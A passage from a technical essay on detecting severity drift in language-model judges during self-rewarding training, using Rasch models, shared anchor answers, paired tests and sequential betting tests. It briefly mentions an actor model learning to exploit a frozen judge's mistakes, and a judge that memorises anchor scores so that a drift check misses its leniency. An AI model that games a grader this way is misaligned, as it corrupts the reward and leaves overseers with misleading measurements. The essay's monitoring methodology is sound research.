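Either cross-grade would have been enough to solve for both unknowns. Having both provides a check, because under the model the two self-scores and the two cross-scores must have the same sum: 0 + 1.3 = 0.8 + 0.5. If the old judge had given the new answers only 0.2, the sums would have been 1.3 and 1.0, and no single severity for each judge could explain all four numbers. (Extra credit for a judge's own answers could cause such a gap, and it would bias the cross-grades as measures of drift.)

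The check works in logits but not in raw grades. In the table, the raw gains are 0.71 for leniency and 0.46 for quality, a total of 1.17, but the average self-grade rose by only 1.09. The difference comes from the ceiling of the scale, not from how the judges treat each other's answers.

### Designs that restore the link

With five checkpoints, the averages form a five-by-five grid, with a row for each judge and a column for each actor. Self-grading fills only the diagonal. No two cells on the diagonal share a judge or an actor, which is why they are disconnected.

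Having every judge grade the same set of anchor answers adds a full column, and having one frozen judge grade every actor's answers adds a full row. The table gives the number of grading calls, including the 500 self-grades, for 100 answers per checkpoint and one grade per answer.

| Design | Grading calls | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-grades only | 500 | Differences between answers by the same checkpoint |
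| Self-grades plus 100 separate anchor answers | 1,000 | Each checkpoint's severity on the anchors and, by subtraction, the quality of its answers |
| Self-grades plus a frozen outside judge | 1,000 | The quality of each checkpoint's answers by that judge's standard and, by subtraction, each checkpoint's severity |
| Full grid | 2,500 | Quality and severity, plus any departure for a particular pairing of judge and actor |

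Using the first checkpoint's own answers as the anchors, or the first checkpoint as the frozen judge, saves 100 calls because the first judge has already graded those answers. Either design then takes 900 calls and produces nine averages. The model has nine unknowns (five qualities and five severities, minus one that is fixed to set the zero point), so the averages determine them exactly and leave no data to test the model. The full grid produces 25 averages for the same nine unknowns, which leaves 16 for checks.

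A good compromise is to fill the first row, the first column and the diagonal. This takes 1,300 calls, leaves four checks, and gives each later checkpoint both of the cross-grades from the two-checkpoint example.

Another option is to have each checkpoint grade its predecessor's answers, which also takes 900 calls. But the drift from the first checkpoint to the fifth is then the sum of four separate estimates. If each has the same standard error, the total has twice that error. A common set of anchors avoids this because the first and fifth judges grade the same answers. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, likewise recommend that all human raters grade the same linking set if most candidates get only one rating.

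The extra grading needed for the link is a weak reason to leave it out. In the run by Yuan and colleagues, the first checkpoint needed at least 47,568 grading calls to produce its training pairs. Grading 100 anchors three times would have added 300 calls.

If only one link can be used, a frozen judge is a weaker choice than a set of anchor answers. A frozen judge does not drift, but the actor's answers can change in ways that exploit its mistakes, as probably happened in the mathematics run that Zhou reported. Anchor answers never change, so the actor cannot learn to write them more persuasively.

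Testing every checkpoint on a fixed benchmark does not detect changes in severity if the test measures only accuracy, as it usually does. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that trains a judge alongside the model it grades, and tests the judge from every iteration on RM-Bench, a benchmark of better and worse answers. Average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, which is good evidence that the judge still recognised better answers. But a judge that scored every answer one logit higher would still choose the same winners, so accuracy could rise or hold steady during any amount of uniform drift.

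### Drift shared by every judge

If the checkpoints share common anchors and are all analysed together, setting their average severity to zero preserves the differences between them. For example, true severities of 0, −0.8, −1.2, −1.5 and −1.5 become 1.0, 0.2, −0.2, −0.5 and −0.5, and the first step is still a drop of 0.8.

Centring hides drift when a researcher analyses each iteration separately. Suppose a run uses three grading prompts as a panel of judges, with severities of 0.3, 0 and −0.3. After a round of training, all three become one logit more lenient, so their severities are −0.7, −1.0 and −1.3. Centring them again in a fresh analysis returns them to 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and the answers appear to have improved by one logit instead.

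The remedy is to analyze all iterations together, treat each judge at each iteration as a separate judge, and link them through anchors. In a chapter for the Council of Europe, Eckes reports similar advice from Linacre, who suggests entering a human rater whose grading causes concern as two raters, one before retraining and one after.

That still leaves any leniency or severity that the judges had from the start. Sunkavalli (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and used existing human scores as the zero point for severity. One model was 30 points more lenient than the human reference, and the other 11 were more severe, by up to 189 points. Using the 12 models' average as the zero point instead left their order and the 219-point spread unchanged. But that average was 88 points below the human scores, so half of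 the models would have appeared lenient.

Human-scored anchors supply a zero point from outside the training loop. The researcher first estimates each anchor's quality from the human scores, then holds those values constant while estimating the checkpoints' severities. According to Winsteps, the software updates all the other estimates at each pass but leaves the anchored values unchanged. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) notes that fixing these values resolves the identification problem, so the analyst no longer has to set any severity to zero by convention.

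When a model scores the anchors, severity is measured relative to that model. If the first checkpoint supplies the scores, its own severity is zero by definition, so it looks neutral even if it is one logit too lenient. Researchers can still measure later drift if they keep the original scores. Rescoring the anchors with a newer judge hides the drift. If that judge has become 0.8 logits more lenient, it raises the anchors' estimated quality by 0.8 logits, and its measured severity returns to zero.

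Sunkavalli also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same essays. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally able year groups would have seen scores fall sharply even though the writing was no worse. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points for a single calibration.

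Human scores also depend on how severe the grader is. Each essay in Sunkavalli's study came with one set of scores and no record of who gave them, so nobody could adjust for severe or lenient graders. It is better to have several trained people grade each anchor and to estimate their severities too. Human and machine grades must also share a scale. Cong and colleagues used separate human and machine models, each with its own zero point, so a quality of 1.0 in one could not be equated with 1.0 in the other.

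### Choosing and maintaining anchors

Detecting smaller drift requires more anchors. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but the smallest, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor with 200 human-scored anchors, which re-scored one after every five ordinary answers, detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset. With 50 anchors and one re-score after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only four.

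With a small set, the choice of anchors can matter as much as the number. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, studied a practical exam in which eight groups of examiners saw entirely different medical students. To link the groups, examiners also scored videos of the same few performances. Adjustments based on three videos per examiner closely matched those based on four (a median correlation of 0.93), but with one video the correlation fell to 0.52. When two analyses used different pairs of videos, their adjustments correlated at only 0.41 to 0.62. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, were more optimistic about small links in general, but also found that they affected estimates for raters, which are the ones that matter for drift, more than estimates for candidates or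 tasks.

Anchors should cover a wide range of quality. If every checkpoint gives an anchor a 5, that anchor can't show which judge is more lenient. A set of only weak answers measures severity only on weak answers, and the judge may treat strong ones differently. The evidence on narrow anchors is mixed. *Exploring the Influence of Range Restrictions on Connectivity in Sparse Assessment Networks* (Wind and Jones, 2018) found that a mismatch between the range of the anchors and that of the other ratings did not systematically reduce precision. But a precise estimate can still be wrong for answers unlike the anchors.

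Selecting anchors by their old scores can also make a judge appear to drift when it hasn't. The judge of severity 0 from the earlier example gives an answer of quality 1 a 5 about a quarter of the time and a 3.87 on average. If the same judge regrades 100 such answers that happened to get a 5, their average will fall to about 3.87, and the judge will seem to have become much more severe. Donoghue and Sgammato warn that the choice of old responses can produce false leniency as well as false severity. To avoid this, they compare the new grades with a second set of grades from the original occasion, separately for each original score. With saved checkpoints, a simpler way is to choose the anchors first and then have both the old and the new judge grade them afresh.

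The preferred answers from the training pairs would make poor anchors because the judge selected them for their high scores and the model has since trained on them.

A version of this second problem arises in exams, where, as Uto notes, reusing tasks to link tests risks exposing their content to candidates. For a self-grading model, the worst kind of leak includes the human scores. If the judge has memorized those scores and reproduces them, its severity on the anchors will measure as zero, however lenient it is elsewhere. In the two-checkpoint example, the analysis would attribute the full 1.3 logits to quality when the true gain was 0.5. Only a change in the judge could still move the anchors' scores, but those scores would no longer represent how it grades anything else.

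To prevent leaks, researchers should keep the anchor prompts, answers and scores out of every training set, including the examples a model imitates when it writes new prompts. They can also test for memorization. Sunkavalli gave each model the first 150 words of an essay, asked it to continue, and measured how much the continuation overlapped with the real text, using newly made essays as a control. The test flagged none of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection. Researchers can also keep a sealed reserve of anchors. If the regular set shows a drift of 0.1 logits and a comparable reserve shows 0.8, the regular set has probably leaked.

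Even a well-kept set becomes less relevant as the model improves. *J-Zero* notes that a strong model rarely writes an obviously bad answer, so telling good answers from clearly bad ones becomes less informative as training goes on. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) warns that a reward can be accurate on a fixed benchmark and still fail when training leads to new kinds of answers. In its own experiments the reward held up well, and its average never exceeded the true share of correct answers. The researchers could verify this because they had an answer key for all 25,600 answers in each run, which is not possible for most open-ended tasks.

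Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically if the standard behind the human scores changes, and the same practice helps when the answers change. A researcher might replace 20 of the 100 anchors at each iteration with recent answers, then have both people and the saved earlier checkpoints score the new ones. The 80 remaining anchors link the old and new scales. If the researcher replaced all 100 at once, with only the newest checkpoint grading the replacements and no human scores on the same scale, scores from before and after the change would again not be comparable.

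## Tests for drift from one checkpoint to the next

Suppose two checkpoints grade the same 100 anchor answers on a five-point scale, and the newer one's grades average 0.15 points higher. The judge may have become more lenient, but grades vary from one attempt to the next, so an unchanged judge could also produce this gap by chance. Testing bodies have several methods for distinguishing real changes in human examiners' severity from chance variation. These methods differ mainly in how many grading occasions they need and in what they assume about how severity changes over time.

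### A severity for every occasion

In the ordinary many-facet Rasch model, a judge has one severity that never changes. The simplest extension adds a term for the occasion $t$:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \gamma_t - \tau_k,$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the extra severity on that occasion, averaged over all raters. An average can't show which raters changed, as Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, points out. If half the raters become 0.5 logits stricter and the other half 0.5 logits more lenient, $\gamma_t$ stays at zero. Other versions therefore replace $\alpha_j + \gamma_t$ with $\alpha_{jt}$, a separate severity for each rater on each occasion.

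When a self-rewarding run uses a single grading prompt, each occasion has only one judge, so $\alpha_{jt}$ is the severity of checkpoint $t$. The difference between the two versions matters when a run uses a panel of prompts. If all the prompts become more lenient together, the change is probably in the weights, but if only one does, that prompt's wording is worth checking.

To test for drift, the analyst divides the difference between two checkpoints' estimated severities by its standard error. With 100 anchors of quality 1 and the thresholds from the earlier worked example, the standard error is 0.11 logits for a checkpoint of severity 0 and 0.13 for one of severity −0.5. The difference of 0.5 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.11^2 + 0.13^2} = 0.17$, so it is 2.9 standard errors from zero. If severity had not changed, a difference at least that large would occur about four times in a thousand.

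Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested Rasch indices of drift and found that they raised false alarms at close to the expected rate. The indices were weak at detecting practice and fatigue, in which a rater's accuracy improves or declines as scoring goes on. They detected these more than half the time only when the effects were very large. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature and found two kinds of change that a severity term alone can miss: some raters' accuracy changed during the scoring, and others changed how they used the steps of the scale.

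### Re-scoring the same answers

The standard errors above come from the model, which assumes that two checkpoints' errors on the same answer are unrelated. The paired t-test doesn't need that assumption. For each anchor, the analyst subtracts the old checkpoint's grade from the new one's and calls the result $d$. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{m}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences and $m$ the number of anchors. The quality of each answer cancels in the subtraction, and so does any error that both checkpoints make on it.

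Testing bodies often run this test on old scripts that new raters have rescored, and the result depends heavily on how they picked the scripts. Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 runs of each. The paired test's false-alarm rate stayed under control when the sample had the same mix of old scores as the full set of scripts. Sampling equal numbers of scripts at each old score guarantees some at the rare scores, but it made the false-alarm rate far too high.

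For example, suppose a pass-or-fail judge passes 80% of answers. When it regrades them, it passes 90% of the answers it passed before and 40% of those it failed, so it still passes 80% overall. A sample of 80 old passes and 20 old fails produces 72 + 8 = 80 passes on regrading, which correctly shows no change. A sample of 50 old passes and 50 old fails produces 45 + 20 = 65 passes instead of 50, so the unchanged judge appears 15 percentage points more lenient, with a $t$ of 3.1.

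Donoghue and Sgammato's alternative, which compares grades with a second set of original grades, gave false alarms in about 2% of cases, whatever the mix of scripts. On average it detected 75% to 79% of the simulated drifts, depending on how they combined the results. The simpler paired test is safe when both checkpoints provide fresh grades.

### How much judges differ, and how much a new version changes

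To plan such a test, a researcher needs to estimate how far a language-model judge's grades might shift and how much they scatter. The most detailed figures come from Sunkavalli. In that study, 12 judges from four providers scored each of the 977 Portuguese essays three times. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from a 2012 automated scoring competition; the provider of the twelfth had withdrawn access to it by then. The study cost about $460 in model calls.

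The judges differed in severity by up to 219 points on the 1,000-point Portuguese scale, but their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Shifting all of a judge's scores by the same amount does not change its correlation, so anyone choosing among these judges by correlation would have seen very little difference between them.

On the English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, while the language models' severities spanned 15% to 33% of it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it sets the extremes of 11 judges against the gap between two people. Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' standard deviation was still about 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair.

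The table splits the variance of the Portuguese scores by source.

| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Essay (within a writing prompt) | 56.7% |
| Judge | 16.7% |
| Judge–essay combination | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 7.8% |
| Writing prompt | 3.5% |
| Judge–prompt combination | 1.0% |

The judge's share is severity. The judge–essay combination is the amount by which a judge consistently scores a particular essay higher or lower than the essay's quality and the judge's severity would predict. Rescoring the essay with the same judge does not remove this part.

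Every judge scored every essay, so Sunkavalli could check the Rasch severities against plain averages, and the two put the judges in the same order. Likewise, if all the checkpoints have graded the same anchors, a researcher can detect drift from raw averages. The Rasch model is still useful for expressing the drift in logits, which corrects for the scale's ceiling, and for subtracting the drift from the self-grades.

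Five pairs of judges were older and newer versions from the same provider.

| Version change | Shift in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. If an update made no difference, the gap between the new and old scores on an essay would be as likely to be positive as negative. Sunkavalli flipped the signs of the gaps at random many times, recorded the largest average shift each time, and required a real shift to exceed 99% of those maxima. Agreement with the human scores also changed after four of the five updates, so at least some updates may have altered more than the overall level of the scores.

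Turning off random sampling changed no judge's severity by more than 9 points. Rewording the Portuguese rubric mostly preserved the judges' ranking by severity (Kendall's tau was 0.89, where 1 means the same order), but rewording the English rubric changed it considerably (0.56). This is another reason to keep the prompt fixed.

These five shifts show that the tests work on language-model judges, but they are a poor guide to how much drift to expect in a self-rewarding run. A new version of a commercial model can differ from the old one in almost anything, including its size and training data, and Sunkavalli notes that the comparisons cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of the software that serves them. A self-rewarding checkpoint is only one round of training away from its predecessor, so its severity might change less at each step. It might also keep moving in one direction,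 which the severity of the Sonnet versions did not do.

### How many anchors a test needs

If the true drift is $\Delta$, the paired test statistic varies around $\Delta\sqrt{m}/s_d$ instead of zero. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm beyond 1.96. For an 80% chance of an alarm, the centre has to lie 0.84 above that cut-off, because a standard normal variable exceeds −0.84 about 80% of the time. Setting $\Delta\sqrt{m}/s_d = 1.96 + 0.84$ and solving for $m$ gives

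$$m = \left(\frac{2.80\, s_d}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 7.85\,\frac{s_d^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Halving the drift therefore quadruples the number of anchors.

This formula explains why Sunkavalli could usually detect four of the five version changes by rescoring 20 essays, but needed about 100 to detect the smallest. The standard deviation of the differences, $s_d$, ranged from 47 to 104 points across the five pairs. With 20 essays, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 29 points if $s_d$ is 47, or 65 points if it is 104. The shifts of 71, 125 and 133 points are above both limits. The 45-point shift is between them, and the reported power of at least 0.86 implies that $s_d$ for that pair was below about 66.

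The 19-point shift is below both limits. If the standard deviation is 47, which is probably close to the true value for the two Opus versions, a test with 20 essays has only about a 44% chance of detecting the shift. The figure of 100 essays raises that chance to about 99%, but about 48 are enough for a researcher who accepts a 20% risk of missing a shift that small.

Monitoring agreement with human scores detects the same changes less efficiently. With 20 essays, the paired test would almost never miss the 133-point shift, while an agreement monitor had a 77% chance of detecting it, or 93% with 50 essays. The agreement monitor also doesn't measure the shift's direction or size.

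Grading each anchor several times is often a poor substitute for more anchors. In Sunkavalli's data, the variance from the judge–essay combination was 3,471 squared points, and the variance from repeated scoring was 1,877. For two typical judges from the panel, the standard deviation of the differences would be $\sqrt{2(3471 + 1877)} = 103$ points with one score per essay and $\sqrt{2(3471 + 1877/3)} = 91$ points with an average of three. Tripling the calls per essay would therefore reduce the number of essays needed by only 23%. Repeats should help more with successive checkpoints if the checkpoints' scores depend on the particular answer in similar ways, because random variation would then make up more of the difference.

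### Three to five checkpoints

A run with five checkpoints allows four comparisons with the first. If the judge has not changed and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, four independent tests have a $1 - 0.95^4 = 18.5\%$ chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure is a little lower because these tests share the first checkpoint's grades. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 1.25%.

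Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction and detects more drift. For four tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with 5%/4, 5%/3, 5%/2 and 5%, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, Bonferroni's correction detects drift only in the first test. Holm's method also detects it in the second, because 0.015 is below 5%/3, and stops at the third, because 0.03 is above 5%/2.

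The table applies the sample-size formula to a judge that starts at severity 0 and grades anchors of quality 1 on the five-point scale. Each checkpoint grades each anchor once, and the grades follow the Rasch model. The last column uses Bonferroni's threshold for four tests.

| Drift towards leniency | Rise in average grade | Anchors for one test | Anchors for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 logits | 0.15 | about 530 | about 750 |
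| 0.5 logits | 0.35 | about 90 | about 130 |
| 1.0 logit | 0.61 | about 26 | about 37 |

So 100 anchors are plenty to detect a drift of one logit but far too few to detect a drift of 0.2 logits. The 0.15-point gap at the start of this section would not be significant with 100 anchors.

Gradual drift is easier to detect when every checkpoint is compared with the first one instead of with its predecessor. Suppose the judge becomes 0.2 logits more lenient at each of four steps, and there are 100 anchors. A test of any single step, at the 1.25% threshold, has about a 10% chance of detecting the drift. A test of the fifth checkpoint against the first, which are 0.8 logits apart, has a 98% chance.

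A non-significant result does not show that the judge stayed the same. To claim stability, a researcher can choose a tolerance in advance, say 0.2 points, and check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the drift lies within it. In the example above, with 100 anchors and an unchanged judge, the interval extends 0.20 points on either side of the estimate, so it would almost never fit within the tolerance. With 400 anchors it extends 0.10 points and can fit. Sunkavalli applied this kind of equivalence test to the judges' agreement with human scores, and none of the five version changes passed.

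### Severity that depends on the last occasion

The methods so far treat severity on each occasion as unrelated to severity on the one before. Human raters usually change gradually or not at all, so Uto's model assumes that a rater's severity today is close to yesterday's:

$$\alpha_{jt} \sim N(\alpha_{j,t-1},\ \sigma_j).$$

This is a Markov chain, in which each value depends on the past only through the value just before it. The standard deviation $\sigma_j$ measures how much rater $j$ tends to drift from one occasion to the next. The analyst also supplies a prior distribution for $\sigma_j$, which describes how much drift is plausible before seeing the data. Uto's default prior has a median of about 0.14.

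The assumption makes the estimates more accurate when ratings are scarce. In simulations where every rater scored everyone, the typical error in a severity estimate fell from 0.244 without the chain to 0.165 with it. When only two raters scored each examinee, it fell from 0.401 to 0.277. (Uto's equation multiplies everything by 1.7, so one unit on this scale equals 1.7 logits.)

Uto also tried the model on real raters. Ten people graded 134 student essays over four days, a quarter of the essays each day, in an order randomized for each rater. Uto asked five other raters to grade in deliberately distorted ways. One of them was told to become stricter each day, and this rater's estimated severities were −1.19, −1.06, 0.08 and 0.32, with a $\sigma$ of 0.67. A steady rater among the original ten had estimated severities of −0.71, −0.71, −0.68 and −0.72, with a $\sigma$ of 0.10.

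For a short self-rewarding run, the prior would have too much influence. Uto's default median is equivalent to about 0.23 logits. Suppose the previous checkpoint's severity is known exactly and the anchors show a drop of 0.8 logits, with a standard error of 0.15. If $\sigma$ is 0.23, the model reduces the estimated drop to

$$0.8 \times \frac{0.23^2}{0.23^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.56.$$

The data could push $\sigma$ upwards, but three to five checkpoints provide only two to four steps for estimating it. Uto saw the same problem with sparse data, where a prior that allowed very little drift smoothed out real changes and one that allowed a lot made steady raters look unstable. Severity in the chain is also equally likely to move either way, whereas training on its own grades might push a judge repeatedly towards leniency.

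The chain also cannot replace anchors, because if no checkpoints share any answers, the priors alone determine how much of a rise in self-grades is attributed to leniency.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, model changes within a marking session by letting a rater's severity towards one person depend on how good the previous person was. The expected shift is $\rho\,\theta_{t-1}$, where $\theta_{t-1}$ is the previous person's level and $\rho$ is a number specific to the rater. With $\rho = 0.3$, a rater is expected to be 0.6 units stricter than usual after someone at level 2 and 0.6 units more lenient after someone at level −2. The model also lets discrimination (how well the scores separate good from bad) vary smoothly as raters warm up or get tired.

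A language-model judge that grades each answer in a separate call has no access to the previous answer, so $\rho$ should be zero. The previous answer's effect could matter if one prompt contains several answers. The smooth curve could describe discrimination across checkpoints, but Mignemi and colleagues built it from ten components and used it on sequences of at least ten ratings. A run with five checkpoints is too short for this curve.

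### Long runs and repeated looks

Reinforcement learning changes the judge's weights at every step, perhaps for hundreds of steps, and developers want to know about drift while there is still time to stop training. They therefore have to test repeatedly as grades come in. Repeating an ordinary test is unsafe because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, 27 independent tests have about a 75% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

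Li measured how often a rolling z-test, which Li describes as the usual industry practice, raises false alarms. After every re-score, the test compares the recent gap between judge and human scores with its starting value. It raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams with no drift on one dataset and 67% on another.

Control charts, which factories have used for decades to monitor production, are one remedy. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations until they become hard to ignore. In a common version,

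$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

where $z_t$ is the shift at check $t$ in standard errors, and the chart signals drift when $S_t$ passes 4. A steady shift of one standard error adds 0.5 per check on average, so the alarm comes after roughly eight checks. A single test at the 5% level would detect a shift that small only 17% of the time. *Detection of item parameter drift over multiple test administrations* (2004) compared this kind of chart with two other methods for test questions whose difficulty changes, using three to five simulated occasions.

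The alarm level has to suit the length of the run, and the analyst usually sets it from data without drift. Li used 60 drift-free streams to calibrate a related method, the Page–Hinkley test. That kept false alarms to 8% on a dataset of assistant answers, but the test then detected the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs.

### Betting against an unchanged judge

Li's own method is a betting test, which stays valid however often the analyst looks. Human raters score the anchors once, before monitoring begins. During the run, the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. With the judge's score $y$ and the human score $h$ both between 0 and 1, Li converts the gap to

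$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2},$$

which is 0.5 when the two agree. Let $g_0$ be the original judge's average over all the anchors. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become more lenient. Each re-score multiplies the stake by

$$1 + \lambda\,(g - g_0),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The analyst may choose $\lambda$ from earlier re-scores but not from the one about to come.

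Suppose $g_0$ is 0.50, $\lambda$ is 1 and three re-scores give 0.60, 0.45 and 0.58. The stake becomes 1.10 × 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.13. If the judge has become more lenient, gains will outweigh losses and the stake will tend to grow exponentially. If the judge has not changed, $g$ averages $g_0$ and the expected stake stays at 1.

Ville's inequality then limits false alarms, because someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets, without going into debt, has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. For the assistant answers, Li ran ten bets, one for leniency and one for severity on each of five criteria. Raising an alarm when any bet reaches 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 10% over the whole run, however often the analyst looks. In the simulations, the false-alarm rate was 2 in 60.

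This test detected the switch between Gemini versions in 60 runs, but all 60 were simulated streams of a single real version change. When Li compared the test with the alternatives, its detection rate for the same change was 97%, apparently because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. Detection on the assistant answers took a median of about 500 ordinary answers, or 100 re-scores. On the second dataset, made up of summaries, the test detected the change in 50 of 60 runs.

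The proof relies on $g_0$ being exact, which holds if an unchanged judge would give the same scores again, at least on average over the anchors. A judge that samples its words at random might not meet this condition. If the stored scores were slightly low, an unchanged judge's later scores would look slightly lenient, and in a very long run the stake would cross the alarm level. Averaging several initial gradings of each anchor reduces this risk.

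### Judge drift or system drift

The betting test is half of Li's method. The other half monitors the scores of a product's new answers and raises an alarm when they fall. A fall could mean that the product got worse or that the judge became stricter. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor test raises an alarm before the product monitor does, or within a set number of answers afterwards, called the guard window. If the guard window passes without an alarm from the anchor test, the rule attributes the change to the product. The reasoning is that a worse product cannot change the scores of fixed anchors.

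This works only if the anchor test is fast enough. With an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores and only 50 anchors, re-scored once every 20 answers, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors, re-scored every five answers, it never made this mistake on that dataset. Li also tested a real change by prompting the same judge to grade more strictly. The rule attributed the change to the product alone in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 answers, and in 10 with a window of 300. On the summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores further, the counts were 5 and 0.

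The rule assumes that one thing usually changes at a time, and if both alarms go off within the window, it attributes the change to the judge. In self-rewarding training both the actor and the judge change at every update, so the rule would often point to the judge whether or not the answers had improved. Li's product monitor also detects only falling scores, while the main worry in self-rewarding training is a misleading rise. The anchor test is the part of Li's method worth using here.

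### Choosing a test for the loop

For a run with three to five saved checkpoints, like that of Yuan and colleagues, the natural choice is to compare each later checkpoint with the first, using paired tests with Holm's correction. The researcher can wait until training ends, have every checkpoint grade every anchor, and report each drift with a confidence interval. A sequential test would allow early stopping, which is unnecessary here, but would have somewhat less power.

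Li's betting test is the better fit for a long reinforcement-learning run. Suppose each training step involves grading 64 answers, and the judge re-scores one anchor for every 20 of them, or about three per step. Detecting a drift like Li's Gemini change with 100 re-scores would then take about 30 steps. This estimate is rough at best, because all of Li's changes happened at once, and a judge in training may shift so slowly that the evidence takes much longer to build up.

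Some drift is almost certain over hundreds of updates, and a test of "no change at all" will eventually detect it even if it is too small to matter. The bet can include a tolerance so that the stake grows only when the judge's leniency exceeds, say, 0.05 on the 0–1 scale. Li's product monitor already allows a margin of that size.

An alarm shows that the judge has drifted, but the re-scores that triggered it tend to exaggerate the drift, because an unusually lenient streak makes an alarm more likely. To avoid this bias, the researcher can re-grade the full anchor set with both the starting checkpoint and one saved just after the alarm, then run a paired comparison on the new scores.

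## What self-rewarding runs show, and when leniency changes what is learned

A judge that becomes more lenient by the same amount on every answer need not change what the model learns. In the first worked example, answers A, B, C and D had average grades of 4.33, 3.33, 4.00 and 2.67. If the judge adds 0.5 to each, the grades become 4.83, 3.83, 4.50 and 3.17. A is still the highest and D the lowest, so DPO trains on the same pair and makes the same update.

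### Where a uniform shift cancels

Reinforcement learning does use the grades themselves, but many versions centre them first. Gandhi and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at one task and converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Rewards of 3, 4, 4 and 5 give the same advantages, because adding one point to every reward raises the mean by one and doesn't change the standard deviation.

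Some older methods subtract a running average of recent rewards instead. If the judge suddenly becomes more lenient, nearly every answer scores above that average, and training reinforces good and bad answers alike until the average catches up.

### Cut-offs and the ceiling

Leniency does matter if a training recipe keeps every answer that reaches a fixed grade. In the earlier 1–5 example, where the answers had a quality of 1, one logit of leniency raises the share scoring 4 or 5 from 68% to 92%. For weaker answers, with a quality of −1, the share rises from 6% to 30%. If the model writes equal numbers of both kinds, and the recipe keeps those scoring 4 or 5, weak answers go from 8% of the training set to 25%, even though the judge separates the two kinds by as many logits as before.

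Gandhi and colleagues use a different kind of cut-off. They drop any criterion that all six attempts in a group pass, since it can't distinguish between them. If only one attempt deserves to fail a criterion and the judge wrongly passes that attempt, the criterion is dropped, and with it the reason to prefer the other five. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of failures would cause 30% of such criteria to be dropped, but only 9% of those that two attempts deserve to fail, assuming its errors are independent.

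The ceiling causes problems even without a cut-off. The table shows what happens when a judge grades two answers, of quality 1 and 2, once each on the same five-point scale.

| Severity | Better answer gets the higher grade | Tie | Worse answer gets the higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| −1 | 36% | 52% | 12% |
| −2 | 18% | 76% | 6% |

A loop that discards ties, as Yuan and colleagues' does, would keep 69% of these pairs with the first judge and 24% with the last. The better answer gets the higher grade in 78% of the pairs kept with the first judge and 74% of those kept with the last, so uniform leniency here mainly reduces the amount of data, not its accuracy. Averaging several grades per answer breaks many of the ties.

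GRPO has a related problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies small differences. If five attempts get a 5 and the sixth gets a 4, the sixth has an advantage of −2.24, the same as if it had got a 1. When a lenient judge gives almost everything a 5, a single 4 may be chance, but training penalizes it as heavily as a clear failure.

Gandhi and colleagues argue that wrong passes are the less harmful errors because they narrow the spread of rewards within a group without reordering it. This holds on average if the judge is equally lenient toward every attempt in the group. If it wrongly passed the failures of only one attempt, that attempt could rank first.

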